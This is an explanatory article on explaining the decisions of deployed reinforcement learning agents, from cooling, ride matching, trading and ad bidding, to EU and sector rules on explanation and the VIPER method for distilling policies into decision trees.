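# Explaining the decisions of reinforcement learning agents deployed outside games

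## Reinforcement learning agents at work, and what there is to explain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its own actions rather than from a list of right answers. The program acts, receives a numerical score for what happened, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that bring higher scores. The method became widely known through games such as Go, but companies now also use it to cool buildings, match drivers with passengers and execute share orders. Many of these systems store what they have learned in a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that turns inputs into a choice of action without explaining the choice. Explainable reinforcement learning is the research field that tries to explain these choices. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers.

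### The learning loop

The running example is a domestic heat pump. Once an hour, a controller reads the indoor temperature, which is 19, 21 or 23 °C, and the electricity price, which is 10 or 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. It then runs the pump for the hour or leaves it off. The controller is the *agent*, a system that chooses actions repeatedly and has learned from reward which choices to make. The two readings make up the *state*, the information the agent has when it chooses. After each action, the agent receives a *reward*, a single number computed from a formula that the designers wrote. Here the reward is the negative of the electricity cost, minus a large penalty whenever the room leaves the band from 19 to 23 °C. An hour later, the agent reads the new state and chooses again.

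The rule that maps each state to an action is the *policy*. (Some policies give a probability for each action instead, and the system draws one at random.) After training, the heat pump's policy comes to six cases:

| Indoor temperature | Electricity price | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 19 °C | 10 cents | heat |
| 19 °C | 30 cents | heat |
| 21 °C | 10 cents | heat |
| 21 °C | 30 cents | off |
| 23 °C | 10 cents | off |
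| 23 °C | 30 cents | off |

A real policy covers far too many states to list in such a table. The small table is useful because a reader can see all of it at once and check any proposed explanation against it.

The agent does not aim for the highest reward in the coming hour. It aims for the highest *return*, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counted less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

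The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a cent spent next hour counts as 0.9 cents now. The *action value*, written Q(s,a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with accurate action values only has to pick the action with the largest value.

The two middle rows of the table follow from a simple calculation. It assumes that an hour of heating uses one kilowatt-hour and warms the room by two degrees, that an hour without heating cools it by two, and that each hour's price is 10 or 30 cents with equal chance. The room is at 21 °C and the price is 10. If the pump runs now, it costs 10 cents and the room reaches 23 °C, then returns to 21 °C after an hour with the pump off. If the pump stays off now, the room falls to 19 °C and the pump has to run the next hour at an average price of 20 cents, which counts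 as 18 after discounting. The room is then also back at 21 °C, so everything afterwards is the same, and Q is 8 cents higher for heating than for waiting. When the price is 30, heating now costs 30 cents and waiting costs 18, so waiting is better.

The agent has to estimate action values from experience because it is not given this calculation. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the two usual ways to do this. Monte Carlo evaluation adds up the rewards that followed an action and moves the estimate towards that sum. Temporal-difference learning updates sooner, moving the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

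### Why an action is harder to account for than a label

A classifier, such as a program that sorts X-rays into healthy and diseased, takes one input and gives one output, and somebody can usually check later whether the output was right. An agent's action has no such label. The heat pump at 21 °C runs because electricity may be expensive in the next hour, not because the room is cold, and the next hour's price is not in the state. An explanation that cites only the two readings is accurate but omits the purpose of the action.

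The reward formula, which people choose, matters just as much. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, train an agent to move bicycles between five stations in a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. Their reward subtracts 100 for each bicycle missing when somebody wants one and 0.01 for each bicycle moved, so one shortage weighs as much as ten thousand transfers. That ratio would explain to an operator why such an agent moved so many bicycles for so little gain, but inspecting the agent's network would not show whether the ratio was sensible.

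An agent's behavior also depends on its training history, which is too long for anyone to have watched in full and can leave odd gaps in what the agent learns. Luo and colleagues found such a gap when they trained networks to predict the energy use of a building's cooling plant. Their data came from the plant's existing controller, a set of fixed rules that took many of the same actions throughout. The networks predicted energy use well, but often from the weather and other readings alone, without using the actions. Networks that did this were useless for choosing actions, but their prediction error was low, so the engineers discovered the problem only because they looked for it.

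### Three questions, and the terms for answering them

People who ask for an explanation of an agent may want to know what it does in general, why it took a particular action, or what outcome it expects. For the heat pump, the table shows what the agent does in general. At 21 °C and 10 cents, the agent turned the pump on because the price was low. At 30 cents, it would have left the pump off. The expected outcome is that spending 10 cents now avoids a cost worth 18 cents.

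Having one answer does not give you the others. People may be able to read a policy in full and still be unable to justify it. The table describes the policy completely but does not include the 18 cents. If the supplier changed its tariff so that fewer than one hour in eighteen cost 30 cents, waiting would become the better choice at 21 °C even when the price was 10 cents, and the table would stay the same.

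Researchers call an explanation of the whole policy *global* and an explanation of one decision *local*. Saulières adds a level in between, the explanation of a particular sequence of actions, which people often want after something has gone wrong.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2024) use "interpretability" only for a property of the model itself and "explainability" for an operation that somebody performs on it afterwards. Similarly, a policy is *interpretable by design* if people can read its own workings without needing a second model to explain it. A *post-hoc explanation* is produced after training, from outside, for a policy that stays opaque. One kind, the *attribution*, gives each input, such as price or temperature, a share of the credit for an output. Another, the *counterfactual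 explanation*, states what would have had to differ for the agent to act otherwise, as in the remark above about 30 cents.

A *surrogate* is a simpler model fitted to imitate a trained policy. Its *fidelity* is how often it agrees with that policy over a stated set of states, so it depends on which states are included. The surrogate "heat only at 19 °C" matches the heat pump's policy in five of the six rows, a fidelity of 83 percent. But under the assumptions above, the room is at 21 °C every other hour, and in half of those hours the price is 10. Over the hours of actual operation, the surrogate is therefore wrong a quarter of the time, a fidelity of 75 percent. The row it misses is also the one in which the pump heats because power is cheap, which is presumably why the household bought a learning controller.

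### Agents in service, and what their operators can see

Rawat (2026) reports in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that field applications outside games, robotics and the training of language models are rare, and that few are adequately documented. It therefore matters how close each system has come to deployment. Some systems make live decisions in a working business. Others have been tested with real users, equipment or records. The AI Clinician, which suggests drug doses for patients with sepsis, is in this second group because its developers evaluated it against past hospital records. The bike-sharing agent, like most agents in the literature, has run only in simulation.

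**Cooling.** Google's data centres are the best-known case. In 2016 the company's AI laboratory tested a system that recommended settings to the operators of a live data centre, and DeepMind (2016) reported that cooling used 40 percent less energy. The operators learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort. By 2018 a successor was controlling the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that every five minutes the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how combinations of actions will affect energy use and sends the best permitted combination to the plant. They put the average saving at around 30 percent. They do not call the system reinforcement learning, but Luo and colleagues say that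 their own reinforcement learning algorithm is similar to it.

Google's operators control the system's limits. They define safety constraints, which the software checks once in the cloud and again on site. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence, and the operators can return to the old rules at any time. Gamble and Gao don't mention the system giving operators reasons for individual actions. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, was amazed to see the system use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which lowered the energy needed for cooling. He could see why this made sense, but apparently from watching the plant and knowing how it works rather than from an explanation by the system.

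The move to direct control also removed the step through which operators had learned the new practices. Under the 2016 arrangement, a person reviewed every recommendation before anyone acted on it.

Luo and colleagues worked with the building-systems company Trane to test the approach in three-month live trials at each of two commercial sites: a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The agent and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days, and the agent used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Every five minutes, the agent read 50 measurements, considered up to 100,000 combinations of twelve settings, discarded those that broke a constraint or seemed likely to, and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use.

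The paper describes how the engineers came to trust the agent. To catch networks whose predictions ignored the agent's actions, they wrote what they call unit tests. In one, they took a recorded situation with two chillers running and little demand for cooling, changed the number of chillers to one, and checked whether predicted energy use fell as it should. Tests of a few dozen such relationships, drawn from experts and past data, became the main criterion for deploying a new model. The engineers also regularly compared the agent's decisions with those of the rule-based controller. This helped show that the agent's tendency to choose colder condenser water made the cooling towers work harder and the chillers less, for a net saving.

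All of this mainly served the people who built the agent. The team did make one mathematical choice partly for the facility managers. The networks predict energy use over a fixed period of 15 minutes, which managers understand more easily than a discounted sum. The managers had to state what they wanted in a form the agent could use, which came to 59 constraints on actions and 24 on measurements. They could quickly tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but writing the rules in advance was much harder, and some of the first attempts left the agent with no permitted action.

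**Driver matching.** The ride-hailing company Lyft put a reinforcement learning agent into service in all its markets in 2021. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, treat each driver as the agent. The state is the driver's place and time together with local supply and demand, an action is to serve a request or stay idle, and the reward is the fare. From completed trips the system learns V(s), the amount an average driver in state s will go on to earn. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am earns $300 and another earns $150, the estimate for that state is $225. Ignoring cancellations, the worth of a trip is then

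r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the fare, d the length of the trip and s′ the state at its destination. A modest fare to a busy district can beat a good fare to an empty one. Every few seconds the software collects the waiting riders and free drivers and finds the set of matches with the highest total worth.

Lyft tested the system by switching it on and off for whole regions at a time, because if it had split drivers into two groups, one group's trips would have affected the other's. With the agent on, ride requests left without a driver fell by 13 percent and rider cancellations by 3 percent. The company estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

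Lyft's engineers judged a deep neural network for V(s) "not transparent enough" for so critical a component and chose a weighted sum instead, with separate terms for map zones, times of day and vehicle types. They can plot the result as a heatmap and see the value of a driver spread from downtown at night to the whole Bay Area on a weekday morning. This is a good global account of what the system has learned, but it explains a single match less well, because who gets which rider depends on every other driver and request in the same few seconds. The values also change continually as new trips come in, so an explanation can go out of date within hours. Azagirre and colleagues do not describe any explanation for drivers or riders.

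Even inside the company, the readable sum did not resolve every concern. "You give away a lot of control," Sébastien Martin, who worked on the project, says in Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023). If the pricing team runs an experiment while the matching agent is adjusting itself, neither team can easily tell what caused the result. Martin also worries that people who lose their sense of what is happening will struggle to keep improving the system.

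Uber made the opposite choice, relying on monitoring instead of a readable model. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a deep network that estimates the value of a driver's state and is live in over 400 cities. In tests like Lyft's, driver earnings rose by 0.52 percent and rider cancellations fell by 2.2 percent. The engineers group the network's predictions by area and time and compare them with what drivers in those groups went on to earn. If the two diverge, the matching software automatically gives the network less influence. Uber also uses dashboards and anomaly detection. These checks show whether the expected outcomes are right on average, but they don't explain any individual match. They are also slow, because the true effect of a match often appears only hours later.

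**Order execution.** A broker with a large order to buy shares has to split it up, because buying everything at once drives up the price. Aiden, a system from Royal Bank of Canada, decides how aggressively to trade at each moment. It is in live use, and a bank-sponsored piece in the trade magazine The TRADE announced that it was available to clients in Britain and Europe. According to RBC Borealis, the bank's AI research arm, Aiden uses a neural network with several hundred inputs, some about the market and some about its own recent behaviour. The reward depends on how the prices Aiden obtains compare with the volume-weighted average market price over the period, which isn't known until the period ends. Aiden is trained in a simulated market built from historical data.

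Single decisions are especially hard to explain here. The network carries a memory from one step to the next, so the current inputs do not fully determine what it does. It also outputs a set of probabilities from which the system draws an action at random, so the reason it bought at a particular moment is partly chance. On its website, the bank promises clients better results and insights "in a measurable and explainable way" (RBC Borealis' *About Aiden*). A client can measure the results by comparing the price obtained with the benchmark, but the bank does not say how it explains an individual order. In slides on reinforcement learning at the bank, Taylor lists trust, debugging, sales and finding out what went wrong as reasons for wanting explanations, and calls the subject an active area of research.

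A 2026 post from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, describes a similar agent that has so far traded only in simulation. The agent beat a schedule that spreads an order evenly over time in about two-thirds of the runs. According to the post, "algorithm decided" is unlikely to satisfy a regulator, and the law on automated decisions supports this.

**Advertising bids.** Meta used reinforcement learning to tune its automated bidders without putting a neural network into production. Because these bidders spend advertisers' money, Rawat writes, explainability matters as much as raw performance. The company already had a formula that turned the state of a campaign into a bid, with a couple of dozen adjustable numbers. Korenkevych and colleagues at Meta used reinforcement learning to find better values for those numbers, working offline from the records of about 200,000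 campaigns. They then put only the new numbers into production and discarded the networks that had done the learning. The engineers who run the bidder still have the same formula and can work out by hand why it made a given bid. It is harder to explain why the numbers have the values they do, and the discarded networks might have helped with that.

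## What operators, affected people and the law ask for

People who ask for an explanation of an agent usually intend to act on the explanation. A *developer*, who builds the agent, wants to repair it. An *operator*, who runs the agent, has to decide whether to override an action or let it stand. An *affected person*, who is subject to the agent's decisions, may want to contest one. A *supervisor*, such as a bank regulator or a data protection authority, decides whether to approve the agent, or later whether its owner has broken the rules.

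These jobs call for different information. Luo and colleagues used prediction tests to help repair their cooling models, but those tests would mean nothing to a shopper in the building. An operator may have five minutes before the next action and mainly needs to know whether this one is safe. A driver who keeps getting poor trips has weeks to think about it but can't see the software. A supervisor can demand to see trade secrets, and has to judge how the agent behaves in general, sometimes before anyone has used it.

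The word "operator" here means an organisation that uses a system, which the EU's AI Act calls a "deployer". The Act calls the company that develops the system the "provider", and it uses "operator" to cover both, along with importers and distributors.

### The right to an account of one decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to see the data an organisation processes about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), the organisation must also tell them about automated decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing for them. This duty is clearest for decisions covered by Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

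The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) partly settled how much a company has to disclose, which had been unclear for years. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this did not let her understand the score, but the authority in charge of enforcing the ruling thought the agency had already done enough, so CK sued again.

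The Viennese court that heard the new case appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give CK. The expert listed what someone would need to repeat the calculation: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check the result, the agency would also have had to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

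According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the Court of Justice of the EU's judgment of 27 February 2025, a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected Austria's rule excluding access wherever a trade secret was at stake.

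The words "actually applied" matter a great deal for learned agents, because several methods of explanation describe a surrogate instead of the agent, and surrogates are sometimes wrong. "Heat only at 19 °C" summarizes the heat pump's policy well but is false for any hour in which the pump ran at 21 °C. If a company explained a decision with a surrogate that disagreed with the agent in that case, it would struggle to claim that it had described the procedure actually applied. The Court did not have to consider this, because a credit score calculated from weighted factors needs no surrogate. But the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen quotes the judgment as giving people an explanation of how the company used their data to obtain "a specific result", which suggests that a surrogate's high average fidelity would not be a defence.

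The Court's suggestion to explain how changed data would have altered the result also fits some agents better than others. An applicant's own data largely determine a credit score, whereas a driver's match depends largely on other people. The most truthful explanation might be that the driver would have got the match if another driver had not been two streets closer. That explanation concerns somebody else's data and would go to the authority or court if the company objected to disclosing it.

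Many agents fall outside Article 22. An agent that cools an office makes no decision about a person. If a doctor considers an agent's dose suggestion before deciding whether to prescribe it, the decision is not based solely on automated processing. Driver matching is solely automated, but people can argue over whether a single match significantly affects a driver, even though many matches together determine the driver's income.

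The right might also become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), they would let companies refuse access requests from people who exploit their rights for purposes other than data protection, and would change when a contract can justify an automated decision. The first change could affect the people who most need explanations of matching agents. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026), an article on a European Trade Union Institute study, notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. The study concludes that the proposal weakens employees' data protection.

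Member states have been less supportive of part of the plan. An early draft from the Council, where their governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next step was to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In mid-November Turki still described the GDPR changes as planned, so Articles 15 and 22 remain as they were when the Court ruled.

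### What the AI Act requires, and of which agents

The AI Act reserves its main duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the amended text, published by the law firm Osborne Clarke as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system can be high-risk either because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The first group covers systems that are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring, emergency triage, and safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

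Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may become dangerous or less accurate. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose agent gives no reasons for individual actions therefore does not automatically break the rule, but would still have to show that operators have another way to interpret what the agent does.

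Article 14 requires providers to deliver the system so that the people who watch it while it runs can understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, and decide not to use it or to reverse what it did. These people must also be able to stop it safely, and they must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

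This is a demanding standard for a reinforcement learning agent. Google's operators can leave the automated mode whenever they like, which meets the requirement about stopping. But to override the system well, they would need to tell whether an unexpected action is good or bad. In winter, for example, Google's system produced unusually cold water, which looked odd but saved energy. If operators reversed every odd action, they would lose much of what the agent had learned, but they would not be overseeing it if they never reversed any.

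The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 lists the purposes the logs must serve, such as finding risky situations and monitoring the system in use, but mostly leaves the contents to the provider. A log of only an agent's actions would be a poor record. To check why Royal Bank of Canada's trading agent bought shares at a particular moment, an investigator would need the inputs, the network's memory from earlier steps, the probabilities it produced, the random draw, and the version of the network in use that day.

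Supervisors get more information than operators or affected people. Article 11 and Annex IV require providers to prepare technical documentation that includes the system's general logic and what it is designed to optimise for. For a reinforcement learning agent, that would naturally mean the reward formula. A supervisor could then ask whether one missing bicycle should count for as much as ten thousand transfers. The operator's instructions need not contain the formula, and the affected person has no right to this documentation.

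Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people a "right to explanation of individual decision-making". When a deployer bases a decision about someone on a high-risk system's output, that person can demand an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers cases where a human made the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

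The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not cover critical infrastructure, which is point 2 of Annex III. So if an agent counts as a safety component in road traffic or the electricity supply, its operators are entitled to clear instructions and a means of control, but the public is not entitled to explanations. This may not matter much for traffic lights, since a red light affects a whole queue and hardly counts as a decision about anyone in it. It would matter more for an agent that could cut a household's power to protect the grid. Article 27, which requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights, has the same exception.

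The other gap concerns products, because Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, and a program that suggests drug doses would normally become high-risk as a medical device instead. The hospital would receive the information required by Article 13, but the patient would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, and probably none under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR if a doctor makes the final decision.

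Most of this is not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of a product. The postponement does not name Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2026. But the right in Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that define high-risk systems were also postponed, so the right seems to cover no systems until December 2027.

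Even then, the high-risk rules will apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It isn't obvious how this applies to an agent that keeps learning. Lyft's driver values, for example, change with every batch of trips while the design stays the same. On a narrow reading, an agent could replace everything it has learned without coming under the Act.

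The same regulation narrowed the high-risk class. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. This probably excludes most agents that save energy in buildings, because their designers usually keep the safety limits in separate software, as Google and Trane did, and the old control rules take over if the agent fails. An agent that enforces the safety limits itself could still count as high-risk.

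It is less clear whether Annex III covers driver matching. The annex includes systems that allocate tasks to workers based on "individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". A European service built like Lyft's would value drivers by place and time, which may not count as individual behaviour. If it also used a driver's record of declining trips, the annex would much more clearly cover it.

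The regulation comes closest to addressing reinforcement learning specifically in a new annex, which gives codes to the kinds of system that certification bodies can apply to assess. One code is for "AI systems that learn from their environment". The codes are meant to ensure that assessors understand the technology, and they add no requirements for explaining an agent's decisions. Article 15 of the Act requires developers of systems that keep learning in service to limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. For example, a matching agent might send few cars to a district, record few trips there and then learn that the district is worth little.

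Breaches of the main duties on providers and deployers can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That ceiling does not cover Article 86. Member states set the penalty for refusing someone an explanation, except for some systems that the Commission supervises directly.

### Drivers, patients and pilots

Some rules for particular sectors go further than the general ones, and others barely reach learned agents.

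The Platform Work Directive of 2024 is the most generous law for drivers. Under Article 11, people who work through a digital platform can obtain a plain-language explanation, without undue delay, of any decision that an automated system took or supported. The platform must provide a contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons with them. If it suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and the worker can ask for a human review. Article 9 also requires platforms to explain in advance, in general terms, the main parameters the system uses and their relative importance. The directive covers systems that affect access to work assignments, so it applies to driver matching whether or not the matching relies on individual traits.

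Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. In a country that has not yet done so, a driver generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company and has to use the GDPR, which applies directly because it is a regulation.

These duties would be hard to meet with the matching systems described earlier. Lyft's engineers can say how much each term in their weighted sum contributes, but that would not explain why a particular driver got a particular match. Uber's deep network would make even the general explanation difficult. The contact person would need an explanation of the individual decision, which a dashboard of average errors does not provide.

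In the United States, whether medical software needs approval can depend on whether it explains its recommendations. Federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. In its guidance on clinical decision support, last revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a plain-language account of the software's inputs, its logic, the data behind it and its limits. An opaque agent that suggests doses for sepsis would be unlikely to meet the condition. Its makers could still sell it, but they would have to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective as a device.

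The AI Act mostly does not apply to aviation. The 2026 regulation instead requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had already published detailed guidance in a concept paper of March 2024. The paper separates the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from "operational explainability", the information that pilots and air traffic controllers need while they work, with detail and timing suited to the task. This distinction is close to the one between repairing an agent and overriding it. But the paper covers supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of data, and leaves reinforcement learning to later work. A company that wanted to certify a learned agent would find sensible definitions in the paper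 but no agreed way to show that the agent meets them.

### Why the rules for banks' models fit badly

Banks have had rules for mathematical models much longer than most industries, so their experience helps show what such rules can achieve. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, reviews guidelines on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Few mention explainability, but it is implicit in most. Directors should understand the models well enough to challenge them. Developers should document the theory, assumptions, logic and limits. Independent staff should check that a model is conceptually sound. Under the American guidance, the people who use a model should also be able to question its assumptions when its results make no sense.

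All of this assumes a model that somebody can follow. In a linear regression, a validator can check whether each weight's sign and size are plausible. A deep network has thousands of weights or more that act together, and no one can attribute its output conclusively to particular combinations of inputs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow about seven rules at once, which puts the heat pump's policy, with six cases, just within the limit.

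They also find that the guidelines demand the most explanation for the models banks are least able to explain, because riskier models call for closer scrutiny and opacity makes a model riskier. Outside suppliers often refuse to disclose how their models work. Half of the firms in a British survey said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Regulators vary in how much of this they tolerate. Japan accepts checks based on the best information available, while the United Arab Emirates' central bank considers a bought model unfit for use if the bank doesn't fully understand it. Most of the rules also don't distinguish between audiences, though directors, customers and examiners need different explanations.

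They also point out that banks must follow a set process when changing a model, but nobody has settled what counts as a change when a model updates itself as data arrive, as a learning agent does. An agent that learns daily would need daily approval if every update counted, but if no updates counted, the model in use would gradually come to differ from the one the bank had approved.

The usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, but the paper gives several reasons for caution. Such explanations can misdescribe the model or change drastically after a tiny change in the input, and people can manipulate them to be plausible but misleading. There is also no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. A bank that added a post-hoc explanation to an opaque model could satisfy the wording of a guideline and leave its directors no better informed.

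Pérez-Cruz and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators might let banks use a complex model that they can explain only in part, if it performs better and the banks manage the risks with adequate safeguards. Where models determine how much capital a bank must hold, regulators could restrict complex ones to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum for the calculated capital. Supervisors would also need staff who can evaluate the technology. The researchers see merit in giving customers simple statements of what would have changed a decision, such as how much lower a debt would have had to be for the bank to approve a mortgage.

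The proposal is realistic about deep networks, and it resembles what Google and Uber already do with limits, monitoring and fallbacks. Its weak point is the condition that the opaque model performs better, because a bank that never builds a readable model has nothing to compare the opaque one with. Meta's bidder, a readable formula tuned with the help of opaque networks, shows that operators don't always have to choose between the two. A floor also protects only against errors that somebody has thought to quantify.

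These guidelines are the main source of pressure to explain the decisions of an agent like Royal Bank of Canada's Aiden, because Annex III does not list trading shares for institutions and an order from a pension fund is not personal data. In 2023, Canada's banking regulator published a draft guideline that would require validators to make sure that a model's stakeholders can understand it. How this would apply to Aiden is the kind of question that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want regulators to answer.

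### Almost nothing for the heat pump

Much learned control falls outside these rules, as the domestic heat pump shows. The household has no duties under the AI Act, because people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers. The manufacturer is a provider, but its system is not high-risk if the agent only trades comfort against cost and a separate device prevents dangerous pressure or temperature. No Annex III use fits either, since heating one house is not running a heating supply. The duties in Articles 12 to 14 and the right in Article 86 therefore do not apply.

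Under the GDPR, the household could ask for a copy of its temperature readings if the manufacturer collects them and can link them to a person. It would have little basis for demanding the logic behind an hour of heating, because running a pump for 10 cents has no legal effect and little other effect. The AI Act requires little more of the manufacturer than supporting its staff's understanding of AI, a duty that Parliament and the Council softened in 2026.

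This is defensible for one pump, but less so when one company controls a hundred thousand pumps with the same policy. Each decision is still trivial, but a flaw in the policy could raise bills across a region, or strain the grid by switching on every pump when electricity is cheapest. If the company's system became a safety component in the electricity supply, the duties to operators and supervisors would apply. The households still could not use Article 86, because of the exception for critical infrastructure.

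### Six requirements, and where each comes from

An explanation of an agent may have to provide six things, drawn from these texts and from operators' experience. The six differ a good deal in legal force.

| Requirement | Who mainly needs it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one decision | affected person, operator | law for significant decisions about people; otherwise mostly a wish of users |
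| What change would alter it | affected person | guidance: one possible way of giving reasons |
| General behaviour known before use | supervisor, operator | law for high-risk systems; guidance for banks |
| Known limits | operator, supervisor | law for high-risk systems; guidance for banks and US medical software |
| A checkable record | supervisor, developer | law for high-risk systems |
| Understanding enough to override | operator | law for high-risk systems |

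In this table, "law" includes the AI Act's high-risk duties that begin in 2027 and 2028.

The texts don't support all six equally. Telling people what change would alter a decision is not a separate legal duty, though the Court of Justice called such information potentially appropriate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend it for lay people because it is easy to grasp. It still belongs on the list as a separate item because producing it takes different methods and a person can act on it without understanding the rest of the model.

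The law only partly requires an agent's general behaviour to be known before use. Providers of high-risk systems must test them against measures chosen in advance, tell deployers how accurate they are, and document their general logic for supervisors. The law does not require anyone to give operators a readable version of the whole policy, such as the heat pump's table, and most agents' policies cannot be put in that form.

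The legal right to reasons for a single decision belongs mainly to the people affected by that decision. Operators want reasons too, and often want to know what the agent expects to gain from an action that looks wrong at the moment, such as running a heat pump in a room that is already warm enough. The 15-minute energy predictions gave facility managers in the Trane trials part of this information. Only the expected result would explain such an action, but none of the laws described here clearly obliges a provider to tell operators what it is.

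## Copying a trained network into a decision tree

A *decision tree* is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. Each question compares one input with a threshold, and the endpoints, or leaves, contain the actions. The heat pump's policy needs only three questions and four leaves:

- Is the room at 20 °C or below? If so, heat.
- If not, is it above 22 °C? If so, leave the pump off.
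- If it is in between, does electricity cost 20 cents or less? If so, heat. If not, leave the pump off.

People can follow one path through a decision tree to see why a pump ran in a particular hour, or read every path to see what the pump's controller does in general. But trees are hard to train from reward, because a small change to one threshold can abruptly change the action in many states. Some methods train trees directly, but researchers more often train a network first and fit a tree to imitate it. They call this extraction or distillation.

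An engineer can replace the network with the decision tree, or keep the network controlling the system and use the tree as a surrogate to explain it. The same tree may not suit both uses, because the tree that controls the system best can describe the network poorly.

### How VIPER fits a tree

Much of this work builds on VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018).

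The simplest way to copy a network is to record its actions in many states and fit a tree to the records. The tree can fail once it takes over from the network, because its mistakes lead to states the network never reached. For example, the heat pump's network always heats at 19 °C, so its records contain no hours at 17 °C. If the tree wrongly left the pump off at 19 °C, the room would cool to 17 °C, and the tree would have no recorded examples of what to do.

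VIPER deals with this by letting the tree act during training:

1. Run the trained network and record each state along with the network's action.
2. Fit a tree to these records.
3. Let the tree run the system, usually in simulation, and record the states it reaches.
4. Work out what the network would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the records.
5. Fit a new tree to all the records and go back to step 3.

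After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten games each.

These steps come from an older algorithm called DAgger. VIPER adds a weight for each state:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a)

Here V(s) is the expected return when the network chooses every action from state s onward, and the second term is the action value of the worst available action. If the network always picks the best action, the weight is the gap between the best and worst values of Q(s,a). VIPER draws the examples for each new tree at random in proportion to their weights, so states where a mistake could greatly reduce the return appear more often in the training data. If all actions are about equally good in a state, its weight is close to zero and it is rarely drawn.

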